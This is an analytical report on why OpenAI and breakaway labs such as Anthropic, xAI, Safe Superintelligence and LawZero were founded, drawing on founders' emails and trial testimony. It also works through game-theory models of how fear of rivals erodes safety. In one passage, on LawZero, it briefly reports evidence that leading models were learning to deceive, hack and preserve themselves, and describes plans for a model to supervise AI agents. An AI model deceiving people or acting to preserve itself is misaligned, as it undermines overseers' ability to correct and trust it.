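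Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they did not think any one person should control AGI, "no matter how good their intents are". He also recalled a "hair-raising" moment when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after his death, and Musk suggested passing it to his children. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports both remarks. Altman had an obvious interest in this account, but the September 2017 email partly supports it. Sutskever and Brockman wrote that they had been ready to ignore the long-term question of control "while Sam stood his ground". They also questioned Altman's motives in that email, so they were not simply flattering him.

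### The fear as a reason to grow

From the start, worry about a rival came with a proposal to spend more, hire more or change OpenAI's legal form.

| Date | Worry | Proposed response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk: $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside Google's or Facebook's spending | Announce $1 billion |
| February 2016 | Musk: without the best people, OpenAI will lose to DeepMind | Pay whatever top researchers cost |
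| December 2016 | Musk: DeepMind is "moving very fast" and OpenAI lacks urgency | Reconsider whether a nonprofit was the right choice |
| July 2017 | Sutskever: Google Brain has about 100,000 graphics chips and OpenAI has 600 | Get 5,000 quickly, then an "overwhelming hardware advantage" |
| July 2017 | Musk: China will do whatever it takes to obtain OpenAI's work | Brockman: become a for-profit in 2018 and a government project later |
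| January 2018 | Musk: OpenAI is on a path of "certain failure relative to Google" | Expand OpenAI, Tesla's AI work or both |
| December 2018 | Musk: OpenAI has no chance of being relevant without dramatic change | Raise billions of dollars a year |

None of these responses involved more testing or a slower pace. Sutskever's proposal also went beyond counterbalancing Google, since in July 2017 he wanted exclusive access to a new chip design that would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition".

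Musk's warning of 31 January 2018 followed a message from Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher he had hired for Tesla. Karpathy's figures showed that Google had submitted 83 papers to a leading conference, while the top universities had submitted 20 to 30 each. Brockman replied that night with the clearest statement of restraint in the emails: "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". He said OpenAI should adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, a Cold War phrase for preferring defeat to destruction, and refuse to risk the world in a close race. Two months later Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which promised to stop competing with a careful project that was close to AGI.

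But Brockman put this under the heading "Moral high ground", which he called OpenAI's "biggest tool". In the same email, he proposed growing from about 40 staff at the start of 2017 to 900 by the end of 2020 and building a massive data centre. He believed OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in outline, within three years. Someone who believes that sees little conflict between racing and being careful, so we can't tell from the email which he would have given up if he had to choose.

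Karpathy told Musk that OpenAI was burning cash and could not compete with a company of Google's size. He added that OpenAI might even be helping Google for free by publishing its research. He recommended attaching OpenAI to Tesla, whose car sales could pay for the work. Musk agreed, though he thought OpenAI would have only a small chance of being a counterweight to Google even then. The others refused, and Musk left the board in February.

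That month, Zilis texted Musk that a good future was very unlikely unless someone slowed Hassabis down, and that Musk underestimated his own ability to do so. Musk doubted he could make a meaningful difference. In December he told OpenAI's leaders that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough, and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis".

Altman did not dispute the goal, but answered that OpenAI was carrying out a good plan for raising capital too slowly. At the trial he said that Musk's zero-percent estimate was "burned into my memory", according to Quartz (2026). In October 2020, when Musk complained about OpenAI's ties to Microsoft, Altman texted him that OpenAI could not "hold a candle to DeepMind without many billions of dollars". Musk had left the board more than two years earlier, and Altman was now using Musk's argument and phrase to defend a deal that Musk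 disliked.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the court that this kind of pressure builds because whichever company developed AGI first would have a very large and growing advantage. He called the struggle for that prize a threat to humanity. Musk's lawyers had hired him at $5,000 an hour. He testified about incentives across the field, and eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s ‘Tension’ Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* (2026) notes that he was not there to assess OpenAI's internal safety policies.

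### Were these the real motives?

If Russell is right about the prize, fear and ambition are hard to tell apart, because a founder who fears Google will win and one who wants to win himself will both start a lab, hire the best researchers and raise billions. Their choices should differ when someone else could stop Google, or when stopping Google means giving up control.

Musk faced such a choice in 2018, and he put his own project first. As he left the board, he told Zilis that he would try to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, and that OpenAI had little chance of being a serious force if he concentrated on Tesla's AI. If he had feared only Google, he would have had good reason to leave OpenAI intact as a counterweight, especially since he rated Tesla's chances as small. But he believed OpenAI was bound to fail, which makes the decision easier to defend. According to Lopatto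 (2026), Brockman testified that Musk's engagement depended directly on how likely he thought success was.

OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, argued that Musk ultimately cared about winning the race with Google. Savitt's questions implied that Musk's safety concerns sharpened "whenever someone else had the wheel", as Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* put it. Musk answered that he could have started OpenAI as a company and had deliberately chosen a nonprofit "for the public good". Musk's emails from November 2015 support both sides, because he proposed a pure nonprofit in one and an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it in another.

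Musk's donations to OpenAI are weak evidence of his motive. In 2015 he promised to cover whatever part of the $1 billion other donors did not provide, but he gave about $38 million and held some of his money back during the negotiations over control. That was a large gift to a project that offered him no prospect of profit at the time, but a small one for someone who called AI potentially the biggest near-term threat to human existence.

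Altman's motive is harder to judge. In August 2018 he told Musk that he planned to take no equity in the new for-profit company because he liked being "completely unconflicted". This is evidence against greed, but someone who mainly wanted to run the lab that built AGI would also have been willing to give up equity. His co-founders had already noticed how much he wanted to be chief executive.

The founders used the mission to recruit, but that does not make it insincere. They needed researchers, and the pitch worked because some researchers cared about who controlled AI. Brockman said one member of the founding team had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. OpenAI was paying its founding team $275,000 plus Y Combinator stock that might become valuable. People who accepted those terms gave up money, which is better evidence of belief than anything in the launch announcement.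 Musk and Brockman also knew that a good cause was useful to them. According to notes of a call in September 2017, when Musk was planning to turn OpenAI into a for-profit, he told the others that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

Those notes are public because the two sides were fighting over them. Musk's lawyers quoted him as wanting OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints the rest of the sentence, in which he asked how to move from a nonprofit to a type of company. But OpenAI's longer extracts from Brockman's journal leave out his question about reaching a billion dollars.

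Each release of emails made a different person look bad. In March 2024 OpenAI published messages showing that Musk had backed a for-profit and demanded billions to compete with Google, as Fortune (2024) reported. When more emails came out through Musk's lawsuit that November, Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* led with his co-founders' doubts about Altman. In December OpenAI published the email containing those doubts in full, but its commentary quoted only the criticism of Musk. It also blacked out Hassabis's name in Musk's line about humanity's future, though the name appears in the trial exhibit.

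OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury ruled only on the time limit, so the verdict does not help answer this question. Even a complete set of emails would leave gaps, because the founders often arranged to settle matters by phone or in person. In December 2018, Altman told Musk that he would prefer not to email his thoughts on fundraising and hardware.

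## Why did Anthropic, xAI and other labs start as breakaways?

Within nine years of OpenAI's launch, people who had built or funded it had started three more labs, this time to counter OpenAI or get away from it.

### Anthropic: a loss of trust

Dario Amodei led OpenAI's work on GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT. He left at the end of 2020, and in 2021 he, his sister Daniela and five colleagues founded Anthropic.

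Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, criticised nobody when he explained in July 2023 why he had left OpenAI. He said in Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) that he and some colleagues had held two beliefs more strongly than most people there: that models would keep improving as developers used more computing power, and that more power alone would not give a model good values. The group trusted each other, so they started a company.

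Dario Amodei's later accounts of leaving OpenAI are sharper. In early 2025 he said that OpenAI's leaders had broadly agreed about computing power, but that his group "didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously", meaning safety and the effects of the technology. He declined to give details, according to the transcript in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. In another interview, reported by The Decoder, he said he had left because he no longer believed the leaders were sincere, not because of technical disagreements. He ran the GPT-3 project, but people above him decided on governance, safety studies and releases.

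Amodei may have been discreet in 2023 and franker later, or the rivalry may have changed how he remembers it. Trust comes up in all three accounts, which favours the first, simpler explanation. Daniela Amodei prefers a more positive version, telling Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that the founders were "running towards something versus running away from something". Musk says the founders lost trust in Altman, but his opinion adds little because he left OpenAI's board almost three years before they quit and has since sued Altman.

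Many accounts say that Anthropic's founders objected to OpenAI's commercial turn, and in particular to the $1 billion it took from Microsoft in 2019. Amodei denied this on Lex Fridman's podcast in November 2024, saying that he had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself and that the dispute was over how to do it. It would be awkward for him to say otherwise, because his own company has taken billions from Amazon and Google. But Anthropic's 2021 certificate of incorporation, quoted in Willison (2026), supports his account. It commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI", which shows that the founders planned to build the technology from the start.

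Anthropic's founders were among the earliest believers in the method that made AI develop fast, and they did not leave OpenAI because they wanted AI to develop slowly. They promised better judgement about the same technology, and outsiders find that promise harder to check than a promise to wait.

### xAI: a third option

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023. About two weeks later he signed an open letter that asked every lab to pause training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. In April he told the television host Tucker Carlson that he would offer a "third option" alongside Google and Microsoft-backed OpenAI. He accused OpenAI of training its models to be politically correct, and said Page had not taken safety seriously.

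Musk proposed an AI that would seek the truth and try to understand the universe. He argued that such a system would probably spare humanity because it would find people interesting. This is weak protection, since scientists experiment on many animals they find interesting. At xAI's launch in July 2023, he said he would pause advanced AI if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic, so he would build it too.

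Someone who expects nobody to pause can sign a letter asking for a pause and also start a lab without contradicting themselves. But Musk gave up nothing by signing, because a lab with no model benefits from anything that slows the leading labs.

xAI fails the standard that Musk set at the 2026 trial. He testified that the only way to stop AI "killing us all" was to keep it from anyone trying to make money on it, and that OpenAI could not be safe because it sought a profit. He later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit company, Axios reported. xAI had begun as a public benefit corporation but dropped that status by May 2024, CNBC reported in August 2025. Musk was then suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission.

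### Safe Superintelligence: no products before the goal

Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he voted to dismiss Altman. In June he announced Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They described commercial pressure as the threat and named no rival. To avoid that pressure, they planned to build a single product, a safe superintelligence, and to sell nothing until it was finished. Their announcement said they would "advance capabilities as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead.

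In November 2025 Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that this plan might change. He said that superintelligence could take longer than expected, and that he now placed more importance on releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it does and prepare. This is a respectable safety argument, which OpenAI has long used to defend its own releases, but the head of a company that needed revenue would also have a commercial reason to make it.

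Investors carried most of the cost when Safe Superintelligence sold nothing for two years. They valued the company at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product, so its founders became very rich on paper without any sales.

### Labs with other fears

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist whose research helped make modern AI possible, responded to the same dangers without competing to build the most powerful models. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit with $30 million from donors, after seeing evidence that the leading models were learning to deceive, hack and preserve themselves, according to Fortune (2025). He wants to build a model that makes honest predictions about the world and has no goals of its own. According to Fortune (2026), other developers could use it to supervise AI agents, which act on their own.

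Fear of foreign dominance has also led people to start labs. Former DeepMind and Meta researchers founded Mistral in Paris in 2023 so that Europe would not depend on American AI. Two former DeepMind researchers founded Reflection AI in 2024 to build coding agents, and the company later took up a national cause. In October 2025 its chief executive, Misha Laskin, described Chinese models such as DeepSeek's as a wake-up call for the United States.

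Mistral and Reflection AI both favour open models, which anyone can download and run. People who fear dependence on a foreign supplier see this as a remedy, but those who fear misuse see it as a hazard. Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that he supported open models while they were small, but worried that within two or three years they would become very hard to keep safe.

| Lab | Feared party | Stated remedy | Legal form |
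|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2021) | OpenAI's leadership | Build advanced AI responsibly and set standards that rivals copy | Public benefit corporation |
| xAI (2023) | OpenAI with Microsoft, and Google | A third strong lab whose AI seeks the truth | Public benefit corporation until 2024, now part of SpaceX |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | No named rival; commercial pressure | No product before superintelligence | Private for-profit company |
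| LawZero (2025) | Labs racing to build AI agents | AI with no goals of its own | Nonprofit |
| Mistral (2023) | American AI companies | European models, many of them open | French for-profit company |
| Reflection AI (2024) | Chinese open-model developers (since 2025) | American open models | Private for-profit company |

### The argument for joining the race

In the 2023 interview Amodei put the chance that AI "will go wrong" at perhaps 10 or 20 percent. Anyone who believes that and builds AI anyway has to explain why joining the race beats staying out of it. The usual explanation rests on four assumptions:

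- Other people will build advanced AI soon, whatever the founders do.
- A lab has to be at or near the frontier to influence how the others behave.
- The founders will stay more careful than their rivals, even after they take investors' money.
- Their influence will do more good than their arrival does harm by making rivals hurry.

Altman made the first assumption, that AI is coming anyway, in his 2015 email to Musk, and Musk made it again at xAI's launch. It can't justify a new lab without the other three. For example, if the new lab turns out to be no more careful than the others, its founders have only added a competitor.

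Anthropic's leaders make the best case for the second and fourth assumptions, with an argument they call the "race to the top". They argue that when a careful lab adopts a safety practice and shows that it can still sell a good model, customers, recruits and officials start to expect the practice elsewhere, and rivals copy it to keep up. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Amodei gave the example of Anthropic's 2023 safety framework and said the other companies followed within months.

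The dates roughly fit, since OpenAI published a framework that December and Google DeepMind published one the following May. But the British government had also asked the labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit. Amodei's other example is research into how models work internally. Anthropic funded this research for about four years, with little prospect of profit, and published the results for anyone to use.

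The outcome may also have been worse if everyone who worried about AI had refused to build it. People who did not worry would be running the leading labs, and governments would have only them to consult. Some defenders add that waiting would not have made AI much safer, because chips keep getting cheaper and a later start would have meant a more sudden jump in ability.

In a 2026 interview transcribed by CEOInterviews, Amodei said the strategy still needs trustworthy companies to band together until the others are left with "not much they can do other than come along". He said this works if a majority of the industry is doing the right thing, so a single careful lab is not enough. It should also work best for practices that rivals can adopt without losing much business. A company can publish a safety framework without losing a customer, but copying a six-month delay would put more of its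 business at risk.

### Did each new lab speed up the race?

Anthropic once delayed a product for about six months. According to Amodei, the company had a first version of its chatbot Claude shortly before ChatGPT came out, but held it back because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted "to kind of kick off a race". He believes the delay had real commercial consequences.

OpenAI heard about Claude even though Anthropic had not released it. In late 2022 Altman told employees to fast-track a competing product, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later, according to four people who spoke to Reuters (*OpenAI and Anthropic*, ARY News, 2026). If both accounts are right, Anthropic gave up its head start by holding Claude back, but the race began anyway because news of Claude was enough to make OpenAI hurry.

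Still, OpenAI could launch ChatGPT in two weeks only because it had already done most of the work. Anthropic probably sped up the release by weeks or months, and it is hard to believe that OpenAI would otherwise have kept the model for years without releasing it.

Musk now blames himself for part of the AI race. In July 2026 he told The Economist that backing OpenAI to offset Google, and Anthropic's later split from OpenAI, had accelerated development, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). He gains little by admitting a mistake, so this statement is more credible than most of what he says about OpenAI. His reasoning about acceleration also applies to xAI, which he founded after ChatGPT had shown that creating a rival to Google could speed up the race.

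The Financial Times journalist Madhumita Murgia (2026) also argues, in *Can AI’s leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic produced a race-like dynamic towards ever more powerful models. Reuters found that the rivalry affected release dates and the companies' plans to sell shares. Many advisers had expected OpenAI to file first, but Anthropic filed on 1 June 2026 and OpenAI followed a week later. Anastasios Angelopoulos, whose company Arena ranks AI models, told Reuters that the rivalry was "all-out war" and that when one company released something, the other soon did too. Both companies declined to comment on the rivalry between their chief executives.

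This evidence shows that the two labs react to each other quickly. It can't show how fast AI would have developed without Anthropic, because Google, Meta and Microsoft had the money and researchers to compete with OpenAI themselves. The early breakaways probably mattered most, because Google had no serious challenger before OpenAI, while several labs were already racing when xAI started.

Amodei has called the years since the split "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI. In June 2026 he said there was no point in arguing with people who don't share your vision, and that the outcome would show "who wins in the market" and in public opinion, according to Business Today (2026). But each company sets its pace partly by watching the other, while the groups in a good experiment do not affect each other. Market success may also depend as much on speed as on care.

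Competition can also undermine the third assumption, that the founders will stay careful. Bengio said in 2026 that companies race even when well-meaning people lead them, because it is "a question of survival" (CEOInterviews, *Yoshua Bengio on AI competition*). Anthropic's stock-market filing fits his description. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it builds AI that can improve AI, and that it will not slow down on its own.

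Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, written under his forum name, So8res (2026), he accepts that the founders may face a real dilemma and says he has no confident answer about whether it is moral to build a deadly technology more safely than competitors would. But he argues that people who do so must also do everything they can to "change the circumstances" that force them into it. He thinks Anthropic's leaders fall short. Soares writes that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September 2026 whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject to a former employee's views of Anthropic.

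### Bengio's call to leave

That employee was Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Other researchers had quit labs with similar warnings, but this time important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed the message, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team shortly before to join METR, an independent group that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he wrote that competition makes every frontier company underinvest in safety because "the cost of falling behind is too high".

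In an open letter on 8 October, Bengio asked researchers who prioritize safety to leave frontier AI companies (Bengio, 2026, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*). He rejects the argument behind the breakaways. He writes that each American company believes it must reach self-improving AI first because only it will use the technology morally. In his view, none of them is ready to build it safely, and their safety teams are not slowing the race enough to matter.

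Bengio also wants people to join LawZero and groups like it, so his letter is partly a recruiting pitch, much as OpenAI's case against Google was in 2015. Unlike Anthropic's founders, who left a lab they distrusted and built a competitor, he wants people to leave and not compete.

He concedes that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that staff at the labs have far more information and resources than outsiders. Some work can be done directly only from inside a lab. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith said at the time that he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in November 2025 to help design Claude's character. The employees who endorsed Coxon's warning also made news because they had stayed at the labs.

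A lab that loses the employees most worried about safety may become less careful. The 2020 departures from OpenAI are the closest precedent, and they did not visibly slow the company, which released ChatGPT less than two years later. Nobody has tried a larger exodus, which might slow a lab more, since labs depend on a few skilled researchers.

Critics doubt that LawZero can offer people who leave AI labs a way to affect the outcome. When 80,000 Hours interviewed Bengio in April 2026, it summarised their objections that the leading models are improving so quickly, and cost so much to match, that LawZero's work may arrive too late to matter. Canada and Germany have since promised LawZero more than $200 million, and Bengio says he has a plan to raise billions. Anthropic alone has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, by Mowshowitz's count. LawZero would not need to match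 that if its model only had to supervise other companies' systems, but those companies would have to agree to use it.

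## Why might fear of a rival make a developer less careful?

A team that fears a competitor's success may take risks it would otherwise refuse, even if it wants to avoid a disaster as much as anyone. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman worked out when this happens in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI's launch. Their model of a race to build the first powerful AI can be solved by hand.

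### The race model

The race has these rules:

- Chance gives each team a level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu). Capability covers talent, money and other resources.
- Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions).
- Safety costs speed, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first.
- The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30 percent.

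The parameter μ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1, a team gains as much speed by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If μ is 5, capability usually decides the race, and cutting corners helps much less.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whichever team causes it. It values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity toward the rival. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, but if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

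Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All n teams then face the same choice, so they pick the same safety level, s, and each wins with probability 1/n. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, changes two things:

- Its chance of winning rises by about ε/μ. Each victory it takes from a rival is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team gains e by being the one that built it.
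- If it would have won anyway, its AI is now less likely to work. This costs it ε/n.

Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(n × e). If this value is above 1, they choose full safety.

Suppose two teams start at full safety, with μ and e both equal to 1. If a team cuts its safety by 0.01, it gains 0.01 from extra victories and loses 0.005 from extra risk, so both teams cut. As they do, winning becomes less valuable because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At a safety level of 0.5, the gain from a further cut equals the loss, so the teams stop, with a 50 percent chance of disaster. Each team can then expect a payoff of 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had kept to full safety.

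With three teams, safety falls to a third and the risk rises to about 67 percent. If enmity is 0.5 with two teams, both choose full safety and the risk is zero.

### Which fears raise enmity?

The counterweight motive amounts to high enmity. A founder who thinks Google's control of AGI would be a dictatorship sees little good in Google building it safely. Someone who fears only the technology has an enmity near 0 and, in this model, no reason to cut corners. When Greg Brockman wrote in 2018 that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, he was in effect asking OpenAI to keep its enmity low.

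In the model, a founder with high enmity also has a reason to start a lab. A lone team has nothing to gain by cutting safety, so it takes full precautions. But a founder with an enmity of 1 places no value on that team's success. Entering the race raises the founder's expected payoff from 0 to 0.25 and everyone's risk of disaster from zero to 50 percent. A third founder who feels the same way about both teams also gains by entering, with an expected payoff of 0.11 instead of 0, and the risk rises to 67 percent.

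Fear that a rival is careless can have the same effect as enmity. In the model, a team's gain from winning is its own safety level minus (1 − e) times the rival's, where e is enmity. If the team expects its rival to take no precautions, the second term is zero, and the team has as much to gain from winning as if its enmity were 1. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) finds something similar in a model of races between states, where a state that cares a lot about avoiding disaster chooses less safety against a careless rival than against a careful one. A founder who leaves a lab because it seems reckless may therefore feel pushed to take risks too. A rival can ease this fear by showing that it is careful, but that would not reassure someone who objects to the rival having control at all.

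Emery-Xu and colleagues also point out that enmity has two sources, hostility and the size of the prize. The United States took risks with the atomic bomb because it feared Germany would get one, and presumably would have taken fewer if the other country had been Britain. But even bitter rivals have little reason to reduce safety for a slightly better fighter jet. A lab whose founders bear no grudge could therefore act as if it had high enmity, because it would lose most of its market if a rival won. In that case, founding motives would add little to the pressure that every lab faces.

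Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging teams. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, applies the idea to AI companies and argues that working together on safety would make them less hostile to each other, though fear of antitrust law may deter them.

### Why knowing more about rivals can be dangerous

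The most surprising result in the 2013 paper is that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Its formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 1:

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
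| 0.5 | 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |

A team that knows its own capability but not its rivals' cuts back on safety if it is weak, because it would seldom have won anyway and has little to lose by taking risks. A strong team can be careful and still have a good chance of winning. Disaster is most likely when every team happens to be weak, because then even the winner has cut back on safety.

When every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose enmity is 1, the lead is 0.3 and the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The second team can overtake by dropping its safety just below 0.2. It would rather have a 20 percent chance of success than let the leader win, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.3 to stay ahead. With enmity at 0.5, the same lead would let it choose 0.6. A lab that hates losing therefore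 needs a bigger lead before it will take full precautions.

The paper's abstract states that danger increases the more teams know, but in the table, teams that know everyone's capability are safer than teams that know only their own when enmity is 0.5. Adding teams can also reduce the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, enmity is 0.5 and μ is 5, the risk is 3 percent with two teams and about 1 percent with five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

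### Adding luck to the race

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, which they control with a number called decisiveness. A team that leads by 0.1 wins 52 percent of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 88 percent of the time when it is 20.

In most cases, greater decisiveness means greater risk, since cutting corners helps a team only if a small lead is likely to bring victory. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is above about 6. Below that level, public knowledge is safer, mainly because teams that learn they are far behind stop cutting corners.

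In both versions described so far, only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser runs dangerous tests, as losing AI labs presumably would. Each side then bears more of the risk that the other creates and gets less benefit from its own precautions. When two teams know nothing about capability, luck plays no role, and μ and enmity both equal 1, safety is 0.5 if only the winner creates risk, but 0.25 if winner and loser contribute equally.

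*Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of races between states, concludes that a highly adversarial state close behind the leader will gamble with a risky technology, while a moderately adversarial one will wait until it has caught up. Enmity therefore has the most effect on safety when the race is close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and the United States hurried to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the Soviet Union might have prevented the race by credibly sharing its real numbers. But when the Soviet Union proved in 1957 that it could launch a satellite, the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme.

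The atomic bomb project is a closer parallel to the AI founders' situation. Albert Einstein urged the United States to study the bomb because he feared that Germany would build it first. He later said that if he had known Germany would fail, he "would have done nothing for the bomb", according to a 1947 Newsweek article that Emery-Xu and colleagues cite. They also note that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If fear of Germany had been the only motive, the scientists should have become more careful at that point.

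These cases illustrate the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to fit it and because building many missiles does not show that a country built them carelessly. To test the model, researchers could, for example, ask paid volunteers to choose between speed and safety, and tell only some of them that an opponent who won would keep the whole prize. Neither Armstrong and colleagues nor Emery-Xu and colleagues ran such an experiment, so their predictions about how people respond to a feared rival rest on the assumption that people calculate their own interests correctly.

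### Can a careful newcomer make the race safer?

Armstrong and colleagues assume that every team gives up the same amount of speed for the same amount of safety, but the case for founding a careful lab depends on that assumption being wrong.

With two teams and both μ and enmity at 1, the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If a third team joins that can be fully safe without losing any speed, it wins about 60 percent of the time. The other two lower their safety from 0.5 to about 0.27, but they win so much less often that the total risk falls to 29 percent.

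Suppose instead that the third team is no better at safety than the others but takes full precautions, which slow it down. If the others keep their safety at 0.5, it wins about 4 percent of the time and the risk hardly changes. By this reasoning, to reduce the risk much, a lab founded because its rivals seem careless needs to be better than they are at making AI safe, or much more capable in general. It could also help by publishing its methods, so that precautions slow its rivals less.

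### Can safety pay for itself?

Another questionable assumption is that precautions only slow a company down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), all then affiliated with OpenAI, lists reasons for companies to be careful even if they want only profit. Customers may pay more for safe products, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can fine them. Drug companies also want to reach the market first, and the paper gives these pressures as the most likely reason they don't race to the bottom on safety.

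Askell and colleagues think the same pressures are weaker in AI. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, and much of the harm may fall on people who never bought it. A disaster could also cost more than any company or insurer could pay. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the race model, a disaster is as bad for the winner as for everyone else. If a real company bears only part of the harm, it has more reason to skimp on safety than the model predicts.

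Coming first may not always be worth much. A later entrant can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, which in many industries has mattered more than a head start. AI development may also be a lasting contest to stay ahead, with no finish line. Founders who believed that whoever reached AGI first would control it had more reason to hurry than founders who expected several labs to keep overtaking each other.

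In a footnote, Askell and colleagues describe how fear of a rival could lead a company to release a system that it considers worse than no system at all, because it expects the rival's system to be worse still. The company could believe it was doing the right thing, and if its rival reasoned the same way, both would cause the harm they were trying to prevent.

### A prisoner's dilemma or a coordination problem?

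People who say that labs can't slow down often compare their situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cutting corners whatever the other does. Askell and colleagues argue that it may be closer to a stag hunt, a game named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. If so, each lab prefers to be careful as long as the others are careful too.

The difference is easiest to see with invented payoffs for one of two companies:

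| What the companies do | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 3 | 4 |
| It is careful and its rival cuts corners | 0 | 0 |
| It cuts corners and its rival is careful | 4 | 3 |
| Both cut corners | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the company gains 1 by cutting corners whatever its rival does. In the stag hunt, it does better by being careful if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to be careful.

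Fear of a rival makes it harder for both companies in the stag hunt to settle on being careful. Suppose a company sees being overtaken by a careless rival as a catastrophe worth −3 instead of 0. Being careful is then its better choice only if it is more than 80 percent confident that its rival will be careful too. Founders who left a lab because they no longer trusted its leaders are unlikely to be that confident, so the counterweight motive and personal distrust reinforce each other.

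Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, reach a similar conclusion with a model in which two firms keep improving a technology until they decide to stop. Each improvement increases both profit and the risk of a disaster that would end both firms. While the risk is low, each firm continues regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm would rather stop if the other stops too.

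If both firms are rational and can immediately see when the other stops, they stop no later than the point where the risk of continuing outweighs the profit from pulling ahead. For example, a firm continues if another year of work would raise its profits by 20 percent and carry a 10 percent risk of disaster, but stops when the risk is about as large as the gain.

The result changes when each firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, both firms race until disaster strikes, even though both would have preferred to stop together. Learning sooner what the rival is doing does not always help, because a firm that can quickly see its rival stop may be tempted to wait for the rival to stop first. Fudenberg and Koh define trust as belief in a rival's rationality, and many founders have doubted something close to that in their competitors. A founder who has told staff and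 investors for years that a competitor is reckless will find it hard to believe that the competitor would stop.

Theorists who study races between countries disagree in much the same way. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call the race for superintelligence a trust dilemma, in which the United States and China would both be better off holding back if each could trust the other to do the same. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that a country that races makes its opponent more likely to race. By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that if coming second is bad enough, players race no matter how large the catastrophe might be, because it would hit them whoever caused it.

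Public statements by the labs' leaders fit the stag hunt better than the prisoner's dilemma, in which each leader would prefer to race ahead while the others paused. In January 2026 an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better. But both men were describing a situation they did not expect to face, so their answers required no sacrifice.

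### Can talk of a race start one?

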